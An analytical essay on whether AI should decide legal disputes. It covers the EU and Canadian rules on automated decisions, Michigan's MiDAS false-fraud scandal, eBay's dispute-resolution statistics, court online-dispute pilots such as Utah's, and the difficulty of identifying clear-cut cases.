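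The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply "the law to a concrete set of facts". The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* treats a system that drafts decisions as high-risk even in small claims, and does the same for one that drafts uncontested orders for payment. Software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases by workload is not high-risk. Software that sorts incoming claims by type can also be exempt, unless it recommends whether a claim is admissible. The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as Mishcon de Reya words it.

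The rules also cover private dispute resolution if its outcomes have legal effects for the parties. A tool like the AI Arbitrator would probably count as high-risk in the EU even for a claim of 500 euros.

High-risk status imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight, but it is not a ban. The Act's explicit statement that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity" is in *Recital 61*, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Article 7 of the Act allows the Commission to take a use off the high-risk list if the use no longer poses significant risks. A very good record could support removal, which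 would end the duties but would not authorise a machine to replace a judge.

Canada's federal *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* comes closest to the tiers that supporters of starting small have in mind. It sorts systems into four impact levels, from brief and reversible effects at Level I to irreversible ones at Level IV. At Levels I and II, a machine may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, "The final decision must be made by a human" (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2023 text). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes that rule as still in force in November 2026.

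The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns a system's level using a department's answers to 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A score above half the maximum puts a system in Level III or IV. The questions about the decision and its impact on people supply at most 60 points, or 36%. So a system with the highest possible score on both would stay in Level II, which doesn't require a human decision, unless it scored about 25 more points in areas such as its data or algorithm. Most systems with such serious effects probably would. But the guidance also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer to a question, which can lower the level.

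Safeguards can also lower the risk score. A department that earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points deducts 15% from its score. That would lower a score of 56% to about 48%, moving the system from a level that requires a human decision to one that does not. Departments earn these points for consultation, data quality, fair procedure and privacy protection. A record of correct decisions has a smaller role. It could improve some answers at the next assessment, because one group of risk questions covers how well the system performs for different groups of people.

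The directive has a second boundary, based on the kind of judgment. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive does not cover systems that only apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. The guide also calls for a new assessment when a department starts using a system for different clients or a different service, even if the system has a good record in its old service. This is a sensible precaution against assuming that reliability transfers.

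### If machines made fewer mistakes than judges

A strong argument for extending machine authority is that judges make mistakes too. Suppose a court decides 10,000 eviction cases a year, and judges get 8% wrong where a machine would get 5% wrong. Reserving those cases for judges would cause 300 more wrong decisions a year. A family that loses its home because of a judge's error may take little comfort in knowing that a human made the decision.

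Briggs imagines robots that might eventually decide "almost as well" as judges, so he does not fully address the possibility that they would decide better. If they did, supporters of a permanent limit would have to justify accepting worse decisions from human judges.

But to show that machines decide better, someone has to define a mistake. That is feasible when the outcome depends on whether the rent was paid, but much harder when two careful judges could reasonably disagree about where a child should live. If testers count a decision as correct when it matches the judge's, the machine can equal the judge but never score higher. They would need a better standard, such as facts that emerged later or the verdict of a panel more reliable than any of its members. Even then, testers might count a justified act of mercy as an error.

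The number of extra wrong decisions a limit causes also depends on how much machines may help. The European Commission describes software that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out facts the draft has overlooked. Such a tool can fall outside the high-risk rules if it does not suggest how to resolve those facts. If checks like this cut the judges' error rate from 8% to 6%, the limit would lead to 100 extra wrong decisions a year instead of 300. A society might knowingly accept those errors so that a person decides who loses a home. It would first need to know how many to expect, so supporters of a limit also have reason to want shadow running.

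According to Briggs, courts that keep every decision for judges will face delays, because they will receive a flood of claims without the money to hire more judges. Letting machines decide small disputes, such as those over kettles, would free judges for cases about homes and children. Courts could then afford to reserve large cases for judges. The judiciary's current position rules out this arrangement inside the courts.

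Judges who cannot keep up may make the final decision in name only. Briggs imagines an AI system that works through a whole case and writes the first draft of the judgment, while the judge approves its plan and reviews the draft. He asks whether the public would then really be getting a human judge. The parties might not know that the judge had used AI. In Brazil, where the courts have a backlog of about 80 million cases, judges may choose whether to mention their use of AI in a written decision, although the court's internal system must record it.

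Briggs also worries that judges who mainly review drafts would lose their skill. If so, their decisions would get worse, and the machine would look a little better in each new comparison with them. A limit that preserves only the judge's signature could therefore strengthen the case for abolishing the limit.

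## The case against using small decisions as the starting point

Most supporters of machine decisions would start with small disputes because they assume that mistakes there do little harm, whether they want to expand machine authority step by step or stop it at a fixed limit. Critics respond that even a small sum can matter a great deal to the person who loses it, and that one faulty rule can cause the same error in every case where it applies. They also object that people with little money would have their cases decided by machines while everyone else still had judges.

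### What 300 dollars is worth

A wrong decision that costs $300 is a nuisance to someone with $20,000 in the bank, but the same loss may cause a cleaner with $350 to last until payday to miss her rent or lose the car she drives to work. An institution that sorts cases by the amount in dispute will put both people in the same tier, because a claim form records the amount claimed without showing how much money the losing party has left.

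A money limit therefore caps the amount a wrong decision can transfer, but not the damage it does. The limit also makes mistakes look easier to reverse than they are. If the institution returns the $300 six months later, the cleaner may already have lost her flat.

But the cleaner may also be the claimant. If her former landlord is keeping her $300 deposit, a wrong decision would hurt her, and so would getting no decision. This is more an argument against removing safeguards because the sum is small than against using machines in small disputes. In *Online Dispute Resolution for Small Civil Claims in Victoria* (2019), Tan asks how to balance due process against the economics of low-value disputes, and doubts whether fully autonomous systems are appropriate for them. Scaling the procedure to the sum in dispute makes sense only if that sum is a fair measure of what the parties stand to lose.

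### The same mistake 20,000 times

Small decisions are numerous, so even a low error rate affects many people.

| | Small decisions | Large decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Number decided | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Sum in each | $300 | $30,000 |
| Wrong decisions at a 2% error rate | 20,000 | 20 |
| Money misallocated | $6 million | $600,000 |

Mistakes in the small decisions affect a thousand times as many people and misallocate ten times as much money. But the small decisions also involve ten times as much money in total ($300 million against $30 million), and 2% is misallocated in both columns. The difference comes entirely from the number of cases. A trial limited to 1,000 small decisions would produce 20 mistakes costing $6,000 in total. This comparison is a good reason not to hand over every small case at once, but it doesn't show that a trial should start with large ones.

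Automation can also make mistakes less random. A hundred officials who each get 2% of cases wrong will tend to make different mistakes, so a claimant who is unlucky with one official may do better with the next. But if 2% of claimants have irregular wages and an automated rule gets all their cases wrong, the system is still right 98% of the time, while the same people get a wrong decision every time they apply.

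An institution can at least correct a faulty rule for everyone at once, which it cannot do with scattered misjudgements. But somebody has to notice the fault and have the power to change the rule.

### Who gets the machine

A $25,000 limit on machine decisions would divide people by wealth as well as claims by size. A wealthy woman would have a machine decide her dispute over a kettle, but her dispute over a company would go to a judge. Someone who owns nothing worth $25,000 might never have a dispute large enough to reach a judge. Poorer people would also live with the system's early mistakes, while wealthier people would encounter it only after the developers had fixed them, if at all.

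A limit based on the interest at stake is fairer in this respect. Briggs thinks the public would prefer such a limit. Under it, a tenant facing eviction would still see a judge, however little she owned.

Even when both sides deal with the same AI system, one may be better able to catch its errors. Tan and colleagues point out that specialised legal AI is expensive and largely limited to big law firms and corporate legal departments, while smaller firms and community legal centres mostly rely on general-purpose chatbots. Consumers may not know what claim they have, or have the time or experience to check what a chatbot tells them about it. A retailer's lawyers could spot an invented rule in a draft decision that the customer would accept.

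### How Michigan turned mismatched records into fraud

Michigan's unemployment system shows what can happen when a state automates decisions about people with little money. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud by claimants. A contractor, FAST Enterprises, configured the software, and the agency supplied the decision rules, called logic trees.

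MiDAS compared claimants' reports with records from employers and government bodies, going back up to six years. Any discrepancy could open a case, even if the employer had made the mistake. The software also created discrepancies through "income spreading", which averaged a person's earnings over a whole quarter. (Australia's Robodebt scheme also used averaged income to claim back benefits.) A waiter who earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost his job would appear to have earned $300 in every week, including the seven for which he had truthfully reported no earnings.

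The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, according to the complaint summarised in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (6th Cir. 2019), a federal appeals ruling. The possible answers included "I needed the money" and "I did not understand how to report my earnings or separation reason".

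Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no means of assessing it. Some of the multiple-choice answers led automatically to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant had said she did not mean to mislead anyone, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020). Failing to answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post had the same result. The agency did not explain on the form what it suspected or warn that it would treat silence as fraud. Many claimants had stopped drawing benefits long before and had no reason to check their old online accounts.

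The software usually made its findings at night. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it issued a demand for repayment with interest and a penalty, which could be four times the overpayment. With that penalty, a $600 overpayment became a debt of $3,000 before interest. If the claimant still did not pay, the state could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

The agency found that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. It demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and added a penalty of $18,824. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the agency sent its letters to her old address. It took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk accepted that she had misreported her earnings but said it was a mistake.

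Even a prompt appeal did not always stop the agency from collecting. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman protested on time when the agency demanded $19,910, but it took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later, the agency concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and withdrew the finding. It eventually returned the money.

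### How many findings were wrong

The state's first review overturned 20,965 of 22,427 automated findings, or 93% (Associated Press, 2017). In the final results, reported in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made by itself and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator. In all 62,784 cases, the claimant had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

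In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly called it fraud, because the claimant had not intended to defraud anyone. The error mattered a great deal to claimants, who without a fraud finding would have had to repay the benefits but not pay a penalty.

The harm went beyond money. Michigan dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). Patti Jo Cahoo alleged that the state refused her new application for benefits because of a false fraud finding, and that she then fell behind on her rent and lost her home. The courts never established that the finding caused the eviction, and Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. But anybody without savings can soon fall behind on rent after being refused benefits.

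Refunds could not undo all of this, and some people were hard to find. In February 2019, more than three years after the automated findings stopped, Michigan asked the public to help find about 500 people it still owed money, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

### The lawsuits and the settlement

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. The agency's director turned off the automated findings around August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. In a 2021 ruling in the same *Cahoo* case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan also described a warning from the federal Department of Labor that a finding of fraud "may not be made by an automated system".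 The director replied that she could find no such limit in the regulations.

Under a settlement in *Zynda v. Arwood*, an early federal lawsuit, the state suspended collection and reviewed the automated findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced the settlement. The legislature later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified.

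The *Cahoo* plaintiffs had less success. The district court refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and in 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted the last two agency supervisors immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. By then the evidence showed that the agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs notices and given them a chance to appeal before it took anything from them. The court held only that no earlier case had clearly established that those notices were unconstitutional, and did not decide whether they were.

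Bauserman sued the agency in a state court. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The majority included Chief Justice Bridget Mary McCormack, who later launched the AI Arbitrator. Three months after the ruling, the two sides announced a $20 million settlement. A judge gave it final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

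Only a minority of the people the state had wrongly accused could claim a share of the $20 million settlement. The agency put their number at about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard. More than 3,000 people qualified, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* by Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, the plaintiffs' law firm. The average share was therefore less than $6,700.

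### Would people have done better?

People also make mistakes in small cases, as Michigan's figures seem to confirm. Reviewers reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator. Separately, in the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions that came before them.

Neither figure measures how well officials would have done without MiDAS. The software had selected the cases that went to investigators, and staff could apply the same logic trees, in which case they would repeat any mistakes in them. The 41% comes from appeals, where claimants often produced new facts, so it can't be used as the error rate for all decisions.

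There is some evidence that officials had been more lenient when they had a choice. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised on the project, urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the consequences were too harsh. That reluctance may have let some cheats go, but it probably also protected people who had filled in a form incorrectly. However, CSG proposed that the software recommend a decision and an examiner review it, rather than full automation.

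Human procedures also exclude people, which is a good answer to the complaint about unequal justice when a buyer would otherwise get no decision. This answer does not work for a benefit claimant whom the state has accused of fraud, because the realistic alternative to an automated accusation is an official's decision or no accusation.

### Crude software and no way out

A more capable system than MiDAS would reach the same wrong result if the agency told it to treat silence as proof of intent. Supporters of starting small can fairly reply that MiDAS was primitive, and the district court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". A current language model could read a claimant's explanation, compare it with the date she lost her job and see that her wages had stopped in week six. But it would have no explanation to read if she never sent one because the questionnaire went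 to an account she no longer used.

They can also point out that Michigan did not test MiDAS the way they recommend, which is to try a system on a few harmless cases and widen its authority as the results come in. The agency used it across the state to accuse people of fraud and impose the corresponding penalties. Shadow running would very probably have exposed the problem, because at the error rate the final review found, about 17 of 20 randomly chosen automated findings would have been wrong. MiDAS is therefore strong evidence against treating a decision as safe because it is routine, but weak evidence against a small, carefully checked trial.

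Claimants had not agreed to any of this, whereas both parties must agree to use the AI Arbitrator. Consent lets people avoid a system they distrust, provided that they can refuse without losing the benefit or the sale. But it does not stop a bad rule from being applied again and again. A million shoppers who have accepted a marketplace's terms can all lose their disputes because of the same faulty rule about delivery scans.

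These replies therefore weaken the argument from repeated error the least, and it applies to companies as much as to governments. It is a reason for limiting how many cases a system may decide before independent reviewers audit a random sample. Such a limit would also make sense for officials who have to follow a rigid rule.

Cases shouldn't be sorted by money alone, because a small sum can be a large loss to the person who loses it. This applies to both marketplaces and government agencies, but government powers make the danger much worse. Unlike a marketplace that wrongly refuses a refund, a government can also fine the person four times the amount in dispute, take her tax refund and prosecute her.

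The objection about unequal justice is weaker when a machine offers a hearing to someone who would not otherwise get one and who can refuse it. It applies fully only when the state makes a decision against a person, a machine replaces the official, and the person cannot go elsewhere. People whom companies pursue for small debts are in a similar position, because the creditor chooses the procedure. But a private creditor generally needs a court order before it can take their wages, while Michigan's agency could start taking wages based on its own finding.

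## What the record of online dispute resolution measures

Supporters of starting small can point to a much larger and more favorable record than Michigan's. In a presentation titled *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010), eBay's director of online dispute resolution, Colin Rule, said that eBay and its payment company PayPal handled more than 60 million disputes a year and that software alone resolved 90% of them. However, this isn't evidence that machines can judge unless the software resolved those disputes by judging them.

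### A number from 2010

Both figures are now at least 16 years old. Rule left eBay in 2011, but people have kept quoting the 60 million, including Vos in 2026. Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel (2014), in *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process*, wrote that disputes were increasing along with eBay's sales, which were growing by about 13% a year. At that rate, 60 million disputes in 2010 would have become 98 million by 2014, but they gave the total as "over 60 million", probably repeating an old count.

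The description of the figures has also changed. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Offers a New Way to Access Local Courts* attributes the 60 million disputes to "major online retailers and auction sites" in general, and describes the 90% as financial cases resolved without a judge or mediator. This wording could include disputes decided by eBay's customer service staff, who are neither judges nor mediators. The National Center for State Courts, which advises American courts, used similar wording in *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (2020) and asked, "If it works for eBay, Amazon and Walmart, why not the courts?"

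eBay's latest figures do not settle the matter. eBay's *Global Transparency Report 2025* (2026) counts 135 million active buyers and 56 million listings blocked over intellectual property. It does not give the number of disputes between buyers and sellers, or how often eBay changed a decision.

### How a buyer's complaint ends

Suppose a buyer receives a cracked vase. Her complaint would have gone through four stages in the system that Rule's team built, as he describes it in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017) and as Del Duca and colleagues set it out in 2014:

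1. Software asks whether the item never arrived or differs from the listing, and then asks for details, such as whether it is broken or counterfeit. If a parcel is not yet late, the software can tell the buyer how long delivery usually takes, which may end the matter.
2. The software writes the buyer's first message from her answers. eBay gave buyers no space for their own words at this stage, because an angry first message usually soured the whole exchange. The seller can reply freely.
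3. The buyer and seller negotiate. If they have not agreed within three business days, the buyer can ask eBay to step in.
4. eBay's staff decide who is right, and tell the buyer within 48 hours whether she will get back the price and the original shipping cost.

Software ran the first three stages, which end when the two sides agree or one gives up. People handled the fourth, where they might have to work out, for example, whether a vase cracked before or after it left the seller's house.

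eBay has since automated some outcomes. According to eBay's guidance for sellers, it may accept a return on the seller's behalf. If the seller does not respond, it may refund the buyer without making her send the item back. As with the tracking rule for missing parcels, software can apply these rules by checking a deadline or a record, without deciding which side is telling the truth.

Rule said in his 2010 slides that most disputes ended amicably. If "amicably" means by agreement, more than 30 million of the 60 million disputes were settled. He did not say how many of the rest were abandoned, how many ended because the seller missed a deadline, and how many were decided on the evidence.

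### Tens of millions of unpaid bids

Many of the 60 million disputes were about eBay's fees, not faulty or missing goods. When the winner of an auction failed to pay, eBay still charged the seller a fee, usually no more than 1–2% of the price, and the seller opened an "unpaid item" dispute to get it back. The amount at stake on a $100 sale was therefore a dollar or two. Del Duca and colleagues put the number of these disputes at "tens of millions" a year, which is at least a third of the total.

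Software ran this whole process. The bidder had seven days to reply that she had already paid, wanted to pay now or did not want to pay. The seller could end the discussion at any point and give her a strike, and eBay suspended accounts that collected too many strikes too quickly. Rule notes that bidders sometimes had a good reason not to pay, such as the seller raising the shipping price after the auction closed. The software left the decision to the seller, who was one of the parties, and did not assess the bidder's reason.

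Bidders could appeal a strike. eBay automatically granted every first appeal without telling bidders, and first appeals made up 98% of the total. Staff read only the other 2%. Automatic approval was a sensible way to handle a minor penalty, but it makes the reversal rate useless as evidence of mistaken strikes, because at least 98% of appeals would have succeeded even if every strike had been deserved.

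### Rule's study of returning buyers

Rule also tried to measure whether the system worked, and his study is better evidence than the headline figure. In *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2012), he explains that his team had lost confidence in satisfaction surveys. Users were satisfied only when they won, so the company could raise its scores by paying more claims. Some users also said they would never return but were back on the site two days later.

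His team therefore looked at what buyers did. They took several hundred thousand accounts active in a particular month and separated the buyers who had filed a dispute that month from those who had not. For each account, they divided spending in the three months after that month by spending in the three months before it. A ratio of 110% means the buyer spent 10% more afterwards.

Buyers who did not file a dispute had a ratio of about 108%, compared with 114% for those who did. On average, a buyer who spent $300 in the earlier period would spend $324 in the later one if she did not file a dispute and $342 if she did. Buyers who reached an agreement with the seller had the highest ratio, at 117%, compared with 114% for those who won outright.

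Losing buyers increased their spending more slowly than winners did, but still faster than buyers with no dispute, though the team had expected losing buyers to spend less. The exception was buyers whose cases took more than six weeks. They made up less than 1% of the accounts, and their ratio fell below 108%. Rule concluded that buyers would rather lose quickly than wait, because on small purchases they value their time more than the money.

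The study was large, and the difference held for both light and heavy spenders. But the team did not assign disputes at random. A woman who takes up photography will probably buy more in the following months, and each extra purchase is another chance to receive a broken lens. She is therefore more likely both to file a dispute and to increase her spending, however eBay handles her complaint. The slow cases may also have been more difficult or bitter, so the delay may not have been the only thing that put buyers off.

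Even a randomised version of the study would have measured loyalty to the marketplace, not whether eBay decided correctly. The most surprising result, that buyers who lost their disputes also came back, shows this, because the study would count a buyer as a success if she went on shopping after eBay wrongly refused her a refund. The study also covered only buyers, so it would leave out a seller who unfairly lost her money and closed her account.

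### Resolved and wrong

A case is resolved once it has ended, but it is correctly decided only if the outcome fits the facts and the rules. Both sides can agree to an outcome that doesn't. For example, a seller may refund half the price of an undamaged vase to avoid a bad review.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5849186*, a British complaint from late 2025, concerns a woman who sold a trailer on eBay. The buyer claimed under eBay's money-back guarantee, and eBay refunded the buyer and took the money from the seller's balance. The guarantee excludes vehicles, and the ombudsman thought the trailer seemed to be one. eBay defended its decision at first but repaid the seller after she went to the ombudsman. He could not rule on the decision because it came from eBay's marketplace business, which he does not regulate, rather than its regulated payments company.

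Another seller's complaint failed in 2026 because of the same division, and she ended up with neither her item nor the money (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN-6195491*). She said eBay first told her she could appeal, then told her she could not. The ombudsman accepted that she had lost out, but could not consider whether eBay had been wrong to refund the buyer.

Two complaints are not enough to estimate how often eBay gets cases wrong, and it is unclear whether software or staff made either decision. But eBay could have counted both disputes as resolved before anyone outside the company looked at them.

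### What eBay controls

eBay's system works largely because of powers that have nothing to do with judging. It can hold a seller's funds while a case is open, according to eBay, so a buyer who wins does not have to chase anyone for payment. Sellers also depend on good ratings, which gives them a reason to settle, and eBay can suspend users who misbehave.

eBay also keeps difficult questions out. Del Duca and colleagues give the example of a phone whose faulty battery starts a fire and burns the buyer's family. The buyer can recover the price of the phone through eBay, but has to go to court for the injuries and the damage to the house. Deciding what a burn is worth is much harder than deciding whether a phone was faulty, and eBay never has to do it.

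When a dispute is hard to settle, eBay can also cover the loss itself. It recorded transaction losses of $396 million in 2025, up from $353 million in 2024, according to edgar.tools. These include fraud and the cost of protecting customers. *eBay Transaction Losses Spike 19% As UK Buyers Notice Change* (Morton, 2025) reports that the company's finance chief attributed much of a third-quarter rise to a British delivery scheme, under which eBay promises to cover damage in transit without holding the seller responsible. If an item breaks, the buyer gets a refund and the seller keeps the payment, so nobody needs to determine who was at fault.

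A court cannot settle claims that way, because the defendant has to pay whatever it awards the claimant. It also cannot threaten a defendant's ratings, and it does not hold the money in advance. These differences became important when courts began to buy similar software.

### Modria and the American courts

Rule co-founded Modria as a spin-off from eBay and PayPal, and the court software company Tyler Technologies bought it in 2017. By 2022 more than 80 American courts had tried some form of online dispute resolution, mostly with Modria or its competitor Matterhorn, according to The Markup's *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms?* (2022). The software usually gives the two sides a place to exchange messages and, if they want one, a human mediator. If they reach an agreement, the software drafts a document for a judge to sign. If they don't, the case usually goes to an ordinary hearing.

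The results that The Markup collected vary enormously:

| Court and type of case | Cases in the online system | Resolved or settled there |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Collins, Colorado: traffic, 2021 | 414 | 99% |
| San Joaquin County, California: traffic, 2021 | 6,287 | 90% |
| Florida's 18th Circuit, 2021 | About 1,800 | About 40% |
| New Mexico: small claims and consumer debt, 2019–21 | 6,770 | 2.4% |
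| Stanislaus County, California: small claims, second half of 2021 | 700 | 0.3% (two cases) |

Only 19 of about 80 courts and agencies answered The Markup's questions, and those with good results may have been more willing to reply. Traffic cases are simpler than most disputes. They are also easier to handle online because one side is a public authority that is already taking part, so only the driver has to log in. In a small claim, the software can do very little unless both private parties take part.

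A Michigan official estimated that 65% of eligible cases never went through the state's online dispute resolution system because the second party didn't register. Often, nobody had a correct email address for them. When both sides registered, 54% of cases settled, compared with 70–75% in face-to-face mediation. The online settlements amounted to about 19% of all eligible cases. In New Mexico, auditors called the state's system "ineffective and inefficient". It had cost $150,000 a year and produced about 160 settlements in roughly two years.

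*Online Dispute Resolution for Debt and Small Claims Cases* (Shestowsky and Shack, 2022) is an independent evaluation of a one-year pilot of the Modria platform in Collin County, Texas. Claimants filed 2,148 cases, and defendants responded in 698. Court staff managed to put 341 of those 698 cases on the platform, and both sides used it in 81. Of these 81 cases, 73% ended before trial, about the same proportion as among cases that did not use the platform.

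Technical faults and missing email addresses kept many people out, and few litigants seemed to know about the scheme. The evaluators could not recruit any users for their survey. Shestowsky and Shack think the platform would probably settle cases about as well as face-to-face mediation if more people used it. That's plausible, but the people in those 81 cases may have been unusually willing to settle.

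### Faster cases in Utah

In most states, a defendant who ignores the online system still gets a hearing. Utah made the system compulsory for small claims in the courts that adopted it, and a defendant who failed to register within 14 days could lose by default.

Law360's *Utah's Online Dispute Platform Is Streamlining Small Claims* (2019) reports that people opted out in only 10 of the first 1,021 cases. The National Center for State Courts later found that most cases finished five weeks sooner on average, and that those not resolved online needed fewer in-person hearings.

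But at the West Valley City court, which had used the system longest, default judgments rose from about 43% of cases to 59%. The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah's Chatroom Justice Program* (2022) calculated that this meant 603 more defaults over about two and a half years than the old rate would have produced. The rate hardly changed for claims by individuals but rose from 46% to 62% for claims by businesses. Five payday lenders had filed 83% of the court's cases.

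Samantha Thompson, who had fallen behind on a payday loan, received a five-page summons that gave no date or place for a hearing. The instruction to register was in the middle of the third page, followed by a case-sensitive web address of 55 characters. She missed the instruction, and four weeks later she owed $671.42 for the loan and interest and another $324 for the lender's court costs, which the lender could take from her wages.

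A case like Thompson's improves a court's figures for speed and reduces the number of hearings. She would not appear among the opt-outs either, since she didn't know there was a system to opt out of. The comparison in West Valley City does not prove that the software caused the rise, because the pandemic began partway through the period. In Orem, another Utah city, defaults fell from 51% to 46%, though over a shorter period.

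Defaults also fell in Franklin County, Ohio, from 54% of tax cases to 44% after the court introduced its online system. *Using ODR Platforms to Level the Playing Field* argues that wider access makes outcomes more accurate, mainly by reducing defaults. The argument is good because a court that hears only the lender cannot easily discover that the borrower has already paid. But participation is only a condition for getting cases right, and the court must still decide correctly once both sides have appeared.

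### Two European closures

The Dutch platform Rechtwijzer applied the model to divorce, where the stakes are much higher. Using Modria's technology, it took couples through questions and helped them draw up an agreement about their children, home and money. It closed in 2017 because it had too few users to cover its costs. The couples made the decisions themselves, so Rechtwijzer would not have tested a machine's judgment even if many more people had used it.

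Consumers could use the European Union's platform for online shopping disputes to ask a trader to take part in dispute resolution by an approved body, but the trader could ignore the request. According to *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), the platform attracted two to three million visitors a year, but traders agreed to take part for only 2% of complaints, and about 200 cases a year reached a dispute resolution body. The EU stopped taking complaints in March 2025 and closed the platform that July because it was not worth the cost.

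PayTechLaw's *The End of the ODR platform* puts the total at about 234,000 complaints in nine years, or 26,000 a year. Two per cent of 26,000 is 520 cases a year, not 200, so the figures do not quite match. By either figure, at least 98% of complaints never reached a dispute resolution body through the platform. Traders who ignored a complaint on the EU's platform generally lost nothing, whereas an eBay seller who ignores one can lose the money eBay is holding.

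### Where eBay relied on people

eBay extended its guarantee to more expensive goods by asking narrower questions. Its programme for vehicles covered purchases of up to $50,000. In the version that Del Duca and colleagues reproduce, a buyer could claim if the mileage on a vehicle less than 20 years old was wrong by more than 5,000 miles, or if a vehicle less than 10 years old had hidden engine damage that would cost over $1,000 to repair. The programme did not cover ordinary wear or anything that a reasonable inspection before collection would have revealed. The stakes rose several hundredfold compared with an average $100 dispute, but eBay tried to keep the disputes easy to decide by writing detailed rules.

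Some disputes could not be simplified in this way. In 2005 car dealers complained that buyers were threatening them with bad reviews unless they gave them extras that were not in the listing. Someone had to decide whether a review was factually wrong or whether a buyer had demanded too much, which could require knowledge of car repairs. Rule and his colleagues gave these cases to human evaluators from three outside organisations. Dealers paid $130 to file a case, and eBay assigned cases in rotation so that dealers could not choose the most sympathetic organisation. The evaluators followed four written guidelines but still had to weigh the evidence.

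eBay had more data on disputes than any court, and it still relied on people when the facts were contested. That was a reasonable choice with the software of 2005, and it tells us little about what a current language model could do with the same photographs and messages. The failures in New Mexico and the EU are equally poor evidence against machine judges, because the software there did not judge anything. The most useful part of eBay's record would be the 10% of disputes that software did not resolve alone, about six million a year on Rule's figures. Neither his articles nor eBay's latest report gives the outcomes of those cases or the share that staff decided correctly, so there is no human standard in them against which to compare a machine.

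## How a case comes to be classed as clear-cut

eBay kept contested questions away from its software, so the software's record depends on how well eBay sorted the cases beforehand. Any institution that starts AI on easy cases needs a similar sorting step. A mistake there sends a hard case to a machine that nobody has shown can decide it.

Often no one can be sure that a case is easy until they have done most of the work of deciding it. A claim for a missing parcel can look simple until someone reads the fourth message and learns that the buyer had moved. But if an official has to read every file closely to sort it, automation saves little work. Institutions therefore sort cases by features that are quick to check and that easy cases tend to have.

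### Six tests and the hard cases that pass them

| Test | A hard case that passes |
|---|---|
| The sum is small | *Zhu v. Li*, where nobody could establish who took two parcels worth C$351.08 |
| The subject is routine, such as speeding fines | A driver who says that somebody copied her number plate |
| The documents are enough | A signed loan contract, when the supposed borrower says her son forged the signature |
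| The rule leaves no discretion | A benefit that depends on whether two people live together as a couple |
| Nobody files a defence | A borrower who does not know that the lender broke the law |
| The machine is confident | An economics problem that a model rates as easy and then gets wrong |

Cases on a routine subject are usually simple, but an unusual one may not be. Germany's section 35a requires a rule that leaves no discretion, yet such a rule can still depend on facts that are hard to establish. Claimants can also influence whether they meet some of these tests. A creditor who is owed €9,000 may claim only €8,000 to qualify for a quick procedure, or leave out the email in which the customer complained.

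An institution can apply several of these tests at once. According to the Latvian parliament's notice *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (2026), courts there have been able since 1 July 2026 to order payment of a debt without a judge assessing the individual case. The debt may not exceed €15,000 and must be supported by documents such as a contract or invoice, and the law must set clear criteria for the ruling. The debtor has 30 days to object, up from 14, and the court can correct an automated error on its own initiative.

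These four tests are sensible, but a hard case can pass all of them. Suppose a roofer sends a €9,000 invoice for a roof that leaks. The sum is below the limit, the papers are in order, the rule is clear, and nobody objects because the customer is in hospital for the next six weeks.

The four tests tend to miss the same hard cases, because someone who cannot understand a legal letter will neither object to the claim nor send the photographs that would show a dispute. The tests therefore filter out fewer hard cases than they would if they failed independently. If they did, and each let through 20% of hard cases, only 0.16% would pass all four.

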